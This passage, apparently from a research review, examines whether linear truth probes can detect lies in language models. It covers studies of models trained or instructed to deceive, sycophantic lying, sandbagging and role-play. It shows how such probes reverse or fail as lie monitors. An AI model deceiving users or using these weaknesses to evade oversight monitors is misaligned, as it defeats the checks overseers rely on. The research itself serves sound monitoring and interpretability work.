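The evidence is thinnest for the languages where models do worst. Ahmad and colleagues studied eight major languages. The results for Basque, Hindi and Thai come only from model outputs, so they don't show whether a probe could distinguish true statements from false ones in those languages.

Zhou and colleagues examined activations in Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek and Amharic. Models trained only on these languages arranged translated sentences much as an English model did, and the similarity was far weaker when the sentences were mismatched. They studied sentence meaning in general and didn't test truth. The similarity grew steadily as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, so a rotation may work worst for the languages with the least text. Fitting a rotation also requires translated claims, which are scarce in many of those languages.

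Software faults can make a language's score misleadingly low. DeepSeek-67B first scored 0.501 in Chinese because its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, was faulty and deleted every Chinese character before the claim reached the model. With a working tokeniser, it scored 0.855.

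## Is the probe reading truth, or something that usually accompanies it?

A researcher can vary confounders such as topic, negation and language by rewriting the sentence, but others depend on the situation in which it is used. In most training data for truth probes, the true answer is also the answer the prompt calls for, the one the model is most likely to give, and the one the speaker would believe. A probe may have learned to detect any of these properties instead of truth. The true answer no longer has all of them when a model lies or plays a role, which is when a monitor most needs to detect truth.

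### When the true answer is also the required one

Dylan Jayabahu built a game around this problem in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt, which sets up the conversation, gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model replies with a letter, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so no letter consistently stands for either value.

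| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials, with the secret bit as the label. On these trials, the prescribed answer (the one the model is supposed to give) always matches the secret bit, so using it as the label would produce the same probe. The researcher therefore can't tell from the training data whether the probe detects the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels *perfect aliasing*.

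On rival trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer have opposite labels, so swapping one label for the other turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one. If the probe's AUROC is a for the secret bit, it is 1 − a for the prescribed answer. A truth probe that scores 0.01 on a lying model therefore scores 0.99 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for playing the game well and only instructed others to deceive rivals. The table gives the last-layer AUROC for the secret bit on rival trials.

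| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, gives rivals one fixed value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
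| Mistral-7B, rewarded, gives rivals one fixed value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the ally-trained probe ranks almost every pair backwards, even though another linear probe can recover the bit perfectly from the same activations. The probe worked fairly well on the last two models, which gave rivals the same value regardless of the bit. Perfect aliasing can therefore allow a reversal, but doesn't guarantee one.

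Jayabahu compares the user's role to polarity, and the formula for negated statements also applies here if the prescribed answer replaces the polarity-sensitive direction. With "not", the misleading component dominates in early layers and then fades. In the game, by contrast, ally-trained probes that failed at the last layer had reached 1.000 at earlier layers, as one would expect if the model represents the bit first and then computes its answer. Probing a later layer can therefore help with negation but hurt with the user's role.

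The perfect scores in the last column came from training on both kinds of trial, which used about 700 examples instead of 350 and required rival trials labelled with the truth. A developer who has never caught the model lying may not have those labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. To check this, Jayabahu wrote a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading a result the model had computed. But none of the models that had to infer the bit lied to rivals reliably, so the near-zero and perfect scores on a model that always lies were obtained only with a stated bit.

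Perfect aliasing can also mislead a researcher who trains a new probe for each condition and compares the scores. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 instructions about deceiving rivals. Probes trained separately for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, trained under another instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials without retraining. Under one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so validation on honest examples could not have revealed which probe would fail.

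### Probes trained without labels

Doing without labels makes the ambiguity worse. Burns and colleagues' CCS assumes that few features other than knowledge give consistent probabilities for two opposite answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no property of a question does. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p⁺ = h for the text answered "Yes" and p⁻ = 1 − h for the text answered "No". The CCS formula then gives

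[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The bracket cancels, and either h or 1 − h is 0. The property could be whether the question mentions a fruit.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might not find them, and a linear probe might not be able to express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods find in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. All three methods then classified the reviews at chance. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and many CCS probes did so perfectly. Those probes differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting values.

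A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, this pattern was clear only when the prompt repeated her view several times. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, but almost half of the CCS probes still learned her view on the examples that her outlook affected.

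Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. The activations still encoded the correct answer, since plots showed a large split by Alice's opinion and a smaller one by sentiment within each half. Saying that everyone copies Alice makes the model more likely to follow her, so the experiment may exaggerate how often this would happen in ordinary text. But it shows that a method based on consistency alone can't distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character in the prompt.

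### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

Labels help only if they differ from the confounder often enough. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Maximilian von Klinski and colleagues tested probes from earlier work on data that meets this condition. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. The 15 characters included five from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five from fiction, such as a British wizard and a Party member from *1984*; and five from history, such as a medieval physician.

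The prompts described each character but didn't say how to answer. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, an assistant replied that the landing was real, while a "staunch conspiracy theorist" replied that the government had faked it. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and incorrectly in character. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, with two responses per question from each model.

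They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, even if the character would sincerely believe it. They do this because the user receives the same false information either way. This definition specifies what a probe should detect, but not whether the model represents the character's claim as false while making it.

In the original responses, every true answer follows an assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. In this second setup, the true answer is less likely and departs from the instruction to play the character.

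Three further tests set truth against one confounder at a time:

- **Likelihood.** The model reads a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the earlier answers are wrong. This makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **The character's belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

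Likelihood is a realistic confounder. In Llama's original responses, the true answer was the more likely one in 83% of pairs.

The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe and seven others. They tested eight probes from earlier work, plus a version of the plain-statement probe that they adapted to chat.

| Probe's training data | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
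|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
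| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |

Most of the earlier probes seemed to work when each answer followed its own prompt. When both answers followed the character prompt, several scored below chance. The probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. Its score rose to 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, so the failure doesn't come just from inserting an answer the model would not have written. A likelier explanation is that the model answers the follow-up question in character. For example, a conspiracy theorist who calls the Moon landing a hoax doesn't think he is lying.

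All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. They tended to score a false answer in the right format above a true answer in the wrong one. The exception, trained on "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956, but it ranked every pair backwards on the test of Nora's beliefs.

But compliance can't fully explain the failures after character prompts. The probe trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on compliance but 0.901 after the character prompt, where the true answer also goes against the instructions. Breaking an explicit formatting rule may be a much clearer violation than stepping out of character. If so, "compliance" covers more than one feature, and a probe can be sensitive to one but not another.

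### Training data that sets truth against obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe from simple facts about city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. They used three formats in equal proportions:

| Format | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statement | Krasnodar is in Russia | True |
| Negated statement | Krasnodar is not in Russia | False |
| Question with a forced wrong answer | Told always to answer "No", the model says that oxygen has the symbol O | True |

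For each forced question, the data also includes the obedient answer, "No", labeled "false". The models assigned "No" more than 99% of the probability they divided between "Yes" and "No". In this third of the data, the true answer is therefore both disobedient and less likely than the false one. The design follows the same logic as adding negated statements to cancel the effect of polarity.

The new probe also reads its activation from a different place, a marker that ends the model's turn. This marker is the same after every answer. The table shows the effect of each change, using facts about cities and translations only:

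| Probe | Both answers after the character prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, end-of-turn marker | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in a chat, end-of-turn marker | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus forced wrong answers | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The forced answers fixed the compliance problem, but most of the improvement on characters came from reading the activation at the end of the turn. So the choice of where to read the activation caused some of the apparent confusion between truth and role.

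As von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, the perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The results for characters are stronger evidence, since the training data contains no characters. When both answers followed the character prompt, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. On Gemma 3, the probe trained on pairs of replies did slightly better, at 0.934. Fictional characters were the hardest for the new probe. On the wizard's questions, it scored 0.892 on Llama and only 0.693 on Gemma 3, perhaps because the models' training text so often describes the wizard's world as if it were real.

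The Gemma 4 results also show that the list of confounders is incomplete. In that model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Sensitivity to likelihood, Nora's beliefs or formatting rules can't explain the low score. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain, and the new probe might fail on those too.

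### Does playing a role change what the model represents as true?

A low score on a model in character can mean that the probe detects the wrong thing, or that the model represents the character's beliefs as true while playing the role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to distinguish what a model says in character from what it believes. They studied 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and wrote false statements that each would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". For comparison, they wrote other false statements on the same topics, which the character would have rejected.

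Sturgeon and colleagues induced the characters in Llama 3.3 70B in several ways. The lightest method was to give the model a system prompt or a list of biographical questions and answers. In role-play fine-tuning, they trained it on 300 answers in character. Open Character Training, a more intensive method, trained the model to adopt the voice and worldview in a written description of the character. They also examined *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow harmful material, here mainly bad medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

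To compare the models, they rescaled the probe's output so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also tested how committed the models were to false claims. In one test, they inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, then told the model that many experts disagree and asked whether it was sure. In another, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

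| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Role-play fine-tuning made the model speak convincingly as the character, but it did not move the character's false beliefs far towards being represented as true. When challenged, the model often backed down while still speaking in character. Prompting also produced the character reliably and changed little about how the model represented truth. Open Character Training shifted the false beliefs further towards being represented as true, and the resulting models also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

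The rows use different claims. The figures for role-play concern outdated beliefs, while the rise for emergent misalignment concerns denials of historical atrocities and praise for people who committed them. A larger rise could partly be due to some statements being easier to move than others. But a gap remained even when the characters were trained with the same method and amount of data as the misaligned models.

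The probe may also track plausibility. The outdated beliefs averaged 0.43 on the scale after role-play fine-tuning, which raised their scores by only 0.05, so they must have started near 0.38, far above ordinary falsehoods. The training data presumably included many sincere statements of these beliefs, and a probe for plausible text would give them intermediate scores too. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes might detect coherence or likelihood. The link between probe scores and behaviour offers some reassurance, since the model defended about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average and 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below.

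Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction. But when the probe is retrained, a change in the probe can look like a change in the model, an error Jayabahu describes. For emergent misalignment, Sturgeon and colleagues checked the result with the original model's probe and found a rise at least as large.

The characters were probably not the only reason the plain-statement probe scored poorly in von Klinski and colleagues' tests. The chat format and the choice of layer probably contributed too. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to statements in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, it performed at chance in layers 24 to 30 but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. Von Klinski and colleagues read the same model at layer 18, and their plain-statement probe scored only 0.766 even when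 both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Role-play can have a much larger effect when it builds up over a conversation. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tracked the change in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on yes/no questions with both possible answers, and measured how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones:

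margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, and the sum runs over all questions q. A negative margin means that the incorrect answers score as more factual overall.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, and the margin became negative. We would expect this result from a probe for the required answer, since the training questions came with no such instruction.

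Lampinen and colleagues then trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, using labels that always followed the facts. This resembles the forced wrong answers in von Klinski and colleagues' data, in both form and purpose. Lampinen and colleagues tested the new probe during two scripted conversations. In one, the model came to claim that it was conscious, and in the other it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god.

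The probe continued to separate correct answers from incorrect ones on general science questions, but on questions about the subject of the conversation, it scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on general facts stayed at 95% after either conversation, but fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. Training against one misleading instruction had not made the probe robust to a role that developed gradually.

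The consciousness example is debatable, because the experiment counts a model's denial of subjective experience as factual. The conversation about chakras doesn't have this problem and gave the same result. But two main conversations are a small sample, and the questions had to fit each one.

Several variations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the subject. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it. The conversations had similar effects whether Gemma generated its own side or the researchers replayed a script from elsewhere. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so more capable models may be harder to monitor in this respect.

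Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than changes of belief, and the quick swings during the argument support this reading. But the distinction is of little help for monitoring, because the probe rates the false claim as factual either way.

These reversals contrast with the small effects that Sturgeon and colleagues found for prompted characters. The studies used different models, probes and claims. It also seems especially relevant that the model had already asserted related claims earlier in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, while a system prompt naming a character contains no such assertions. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues has been tested only on single questions, so it is unknown whether it would still work in a longer conversation.

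Short factual exchanges can also change a probe's output. In *Not One Belief*, researchers trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied it without retraining after the user spoke again. The probe's output moved with the answer the model settled on. If the model lies sycophantically, changing its answer to please the user, such a probe may follow the new answer instead of exposing the lie.

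### How much should context change the probe?

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, both relevant premises and irrelevant text changed the probes' outputs. To measure how much of the change was justified, Stefan Schouten and colleagues compared the effect of a relevant premise with that of an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters.

One test used school science questions and Llama-2-7B. A logistic regression probe, trained on examples without premises, gave proposed answers an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. Supporting premises raised the average to 0.78, and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.24. Although these shifts are in the direction sensible inference would produce, an unrelated premise moved the probe's output 0.90 times as much as a relevant one, on average, and random characters moved it 1.04 times as much.

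Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52, so irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of relevant text. A change in a probe's output during a conversation therefore doesn't show that the model has changed its assessment of a claim, unless irrelevant text of the same kind leaves the output unchanged.

Schouten and colleagues also asked whether a model accepts a statement in the context that a premise is incorrect, or relies on its own evaluation of the premise. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version depended more on assertions in the context than the version without instruction tuning did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes models more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against their own evaluation. The same tendency could help explain the reversals in Gemma 3, where the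 conversation contained many assertions on one subject, though the experiments don't test this link.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Even outside a conversation, a fictional claim raises the question of whose truth a probe is reading. Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean according to the programme, but no such city exists. A probe with only two outputs still has to label the claim true or false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used such claims in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* to test how firmly 21 models separate true statements from everything else.

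Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, using statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Some claims that were neither true nor false came from well-known fiction. Others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and the models are unlikely to have read them. The researchers then retrained the probe with one group of fictional or invented claims relabelled as true, and counted how many actually true statements it had accepted before but now rejected.

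The median loss across models stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word meanings. A probe can therefore accept claims about invented places such as Bikini Bottom or Norminsk with little effect on how it classifies claims about real ones such as Paris.

The models' own answers were much less stable. Dies and colleagues placed 100 fictional or invented claims before a question about a true statement, and offered "true", "false" and "neither" as answers. With invented claims in the prompt, the models no longer accepted a median of 51–53% of the city statements they had previously called true. With fictional claims, the median was 17–27%. Familiarity seems to matter, because a model can recognise Bikini Bottom as fiction but has no stored context for the invented Norminsk.

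The contrast between probes and answers does not show that the models' internal representations are more stable than their behaviour. Relabelling changes the probe but not the model's activations, while adding 100 claims to the prompt changes the activations. Because an activation contains thousands of numbers, a linear probe can also easily classify an extra group of statements as true while still classifying the old ones as true. A fair comparison would require applying an unchanged probe to the model's activations on the longer prompt.

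A later paper moves closer to that test. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes with three outputs: true, false and neither. They measured whether a belief P survives when the model considers it together with another statement x that it doesn't reject. To do this, they gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and had a probe estimate the probability of P given x. The stability of P is

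γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classes as beliefs. If the model doesn't reject 1,000 other statements, and P stays above the threshold with 880 of them, γ is 0.88.

That was the median across 12 models for city locations, compared with 0.71 for medical treatments and 0.74 for word meanings. Stability provides information beyond the probe's score for P alone. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more than stable ones with similar scores when a user repeatedly challenged the model. A monitor could use this to identify answers likely to change under pressure.

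The meaning of a low γ is less clear. Most pairs of statements about cities have no logical connection, so the location of Oslo should not affect the probability that Paris is in France. When it does, the model may hold the belief weakly, or the probe may be reacting to irrelevant text, as Schouten and colleagues' probes did. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models, but Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad caution that the shared statements and probing method could also explain the agreement.

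## Is there one truth direction or many?

Some truth probes work on subjects far from their training data, while others fail after a small change of wording or role. Researchers have taken the successes as evidence for one general truth direction and the failures as evidence for many separate ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues argue that neither inference is sound.

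A probe finds one direction that fits its training data, but usually many directions would fit. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and both are +1 for true statements about cities and −1 for false ones. A probe trained on cities will then use the direction (1, 1). Suppose also that for chemistry statements the first coordinate follows the same rule, but the second is −10 or +10 at random. The city probe's AUROC on chemistry is only 0.75, although the direction (1, 0) would be perfect on both subjects. Poor transfer therefore doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because the probe may have missed it.

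Now suppose the second coordinate is always 0 in chemistry. The city probe transfers perfectly to chemistry, but the direction (0, 1) still separates true from false statements only for cities. So good transfer doesn't rule out truth directions specific to one subject.

Ying and colleagues propose that models contain some truth directions that work on all domains, some that work on a few and some that work on only one. A probe trained on a single domain may pick up a mixture of them.

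### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

To test this, they built a dataset called FLEED, after the initials of the five kinds of truth it covers:

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
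| Ethical | "This is wrong", after a description of a wrong act | "This is not wrong", after the same description |
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each kind except the ethical ones, which came from an existing collection. It made false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not". In those four kinds, "not" is therefore a sign that a statement is false, so a probe could rely on the word instead of on truth and still transfer between them. Ethical judgements are a better check, because "This is not wrong" is true of some acts and false of others.

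They also built two datasets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then repeated each question after a short biography presenting the user as an expert, such as a physics professor, who favoured a particular answer. A response counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer and adopts the user's. In the matching honest response, the user favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. It could still succeed by detecting whether the user's claim is true, rather than whether the model is being honest. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lied in this way on only 8.5% of questions, and did so less often when it was confident.

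In the *expectation-inverted* dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement violates the user's expectation, so Ying and colleagues label it a lie. A probe that tracked only whether statements are true would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset.

Three existing benchmarks completed the set. In these, the model itself lies for a purpose, such as playing a role, hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test (*sandbagging*). The main results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were:

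| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Kinds of truth in FLEED | Either dataset of lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Kinds of truth in FLEED | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | About as good as the best single probe |

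Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, including the ethical judgements, so the word "not" can't explain all of the transfer. But these results are close to a best case, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe that gave the best transfer within FLEED. The probes transferred unevenly to the three benchmarks.

The probe trained on all ten datasets shows that one direction can serve them all, but that direction can't be truth in the ordinary sense, because it has to score true statements above false ones in FLEED and below them in the expectation-inverted data. The formula for negation suggests how this is possible. Suppose true statements sit at t + e after an ordinary prompt and at t − e after the request to be dishonest, with false statements at the opposite points, where t represents truth and e represents whether the statement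 meets the user's expectation. A probe along e alone would match the labels in both cases. It would not help with sycophantic lying, where the model always agrees with the user, so the probe trained on all ten datasets must combine e with something else. That probe probably detects something closer to honesty, or to meeting expectations, than to truth.

### Why probes that look unrelated can agree

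Most pairs of probes in this experiment had an ordinary cosine similarity near 0, even when one probe worked almost perfectly on the other's domain. Ying and colleagues therefore compared probes by their *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*, which gives more weight to directions along which the test data vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the test activations. It holds the variance of each coordinate and a measure of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

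For example, take the probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

(1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / (√10 × √10) = −8/10 = −0.8

which makes them look nearly opposite. Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.1, and the two vary independently. The weighted cosine is then

(100 × 1 − 0.1 × 9) / (100 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = 99.1/100.9 ≈ 0.98

The second coordinate hardly changes from one statement to the next, so the probes' disagreement about it barely affects their scores. Real activations have a similar imbalance. Each Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct activation has 8,192 numbers, but in these datasets nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. The thousands of others add mostly noise to an ordinary cosine.

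In a linear fit, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC between pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine (R² = 0.56).

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, showed why the line fits so well. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements in the new domain, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If half the statements are true and each group's scores follow a bell curve, then

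AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new domain's own probe separates true from false almost perfectly, the weighted cosine between the two probes is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities rise with s and level off in similar ways:

| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

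They form nearly a straight line when plotted against each other. The pattern held in three models, at several layers, and for probes trained on gender or standard language tasks instead of truth. In all these cases, the weighted cosine's R² was at least 0.93, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.06. The weighted cosine's R² dropped to 0.79 with difference-of-means probes as the reference, so the rule is less reliable for those probes.

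The weighted cosine measures transfer on another scale, so its near-perfect fit doesn't give a separate reason why probes transfer. The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the true/false labels. When the new domain's own probe is almost perfect, its scores are nearly as informative as the labels, so comparing another probe with it is much like testing that probe on the new domain. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that calculating the weighted cosine also requires labelled data from the new domain. Anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly.

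The result weakens one argument for separate truth directions. Azizian and colleagues concluded that truth directions for different tasks are at right angles, but probes that transfer almost perfectly also commonly have an ordinary cosine near 0. Their finding that probes transferred poorly still stands, because it doesn't depend on the choice of cosine.

Two directions with a high weighted cosine can still have different effects when used for steering. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) rank statements in almost the same order, but steering along them would push the second coordinate in opposite directions.

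### Removing directions one at a time

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues adapted a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a form of *concept erasure*, which removes the directions from which a linear probe could read some property. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe, which gives a direction w.
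2. Remove that direction from every activation, replacing h with h − (w·h/|w|²)w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from numerical representations of words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy. They found that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions. The directions are at right angles because INLP removes each one before searching for the next, so the angles are not evidence about the model.

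In their version, *stratified INLP*, Ying and colleagues first trained probes on all the datasets together and removed five directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also worked well across domains. They then removed further directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. The paper gives inconsistent totals for the shared directions, from 14 to 22.

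In the second stage, they ran INLP separately on each dataset, using what was left of the activations after the first stage. The new directions were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on most others. An ordinary probe trained on the same dataset would not have isolated these directions, because it also uses the more general ones.

The procedure makes the second result likely, because the first stage removes whatever the datasets most obviously share. The result also doesn't show that the remaining directions represent truth. A direction that works only on Gemini's fictional statements may detect something about how Gemini altered them. Ying and colleagues accept that the generated data may contain such cues.

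### Erasing one kind of truth

Their other method looks for directions that some domains share and others don't. It uses LEACE, from *LEACE* (2023), which makes the smallest average change to the activations that prevents linear classifiers from detecting a property. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the direction that separates the groups' averages and reverses the rescaling. For a yes/no property such as truth, these steps reduce to

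h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)]δ

Here μ is the overall average, δ is the difference of means, and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the best direction for reading truth. LEACE therefore measures truth along w but removes it along δ.

The advantage is clear in the earlier example with cities and animals where w points along (0, 1) and δ is (2, 2).

| Statement | Activation | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
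| True, city | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |
| False, city | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| True, animal | (−2, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| False, animal | (−4, −1) | (−4, 0) | (−3, 0) |

After one round of INLP, a probe on the first coordinate still has an AUROC of 0.75. A second round would remove that coordinate and the topic with it. LEACE removes truth in one step and leaves the topic intact.

*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at telling groups apart if and only if the groups have the same average activation. For a yes/no property, LEACE makes the averages equal by removing at most one direction from the rescaled activations, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

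Ying and colleagues erased one FLEED kind of truth at a time, then trained new probes on every dataset. Probes could no longer read the erased kind, as the proof implies. Probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on their own data, so they didn't need the erased direction. But their transfer to other datasets became uneven. They still worked on some and failed completely on others, depending on which kind of truth was erased. One would expect this if different groups of domains share different directions.

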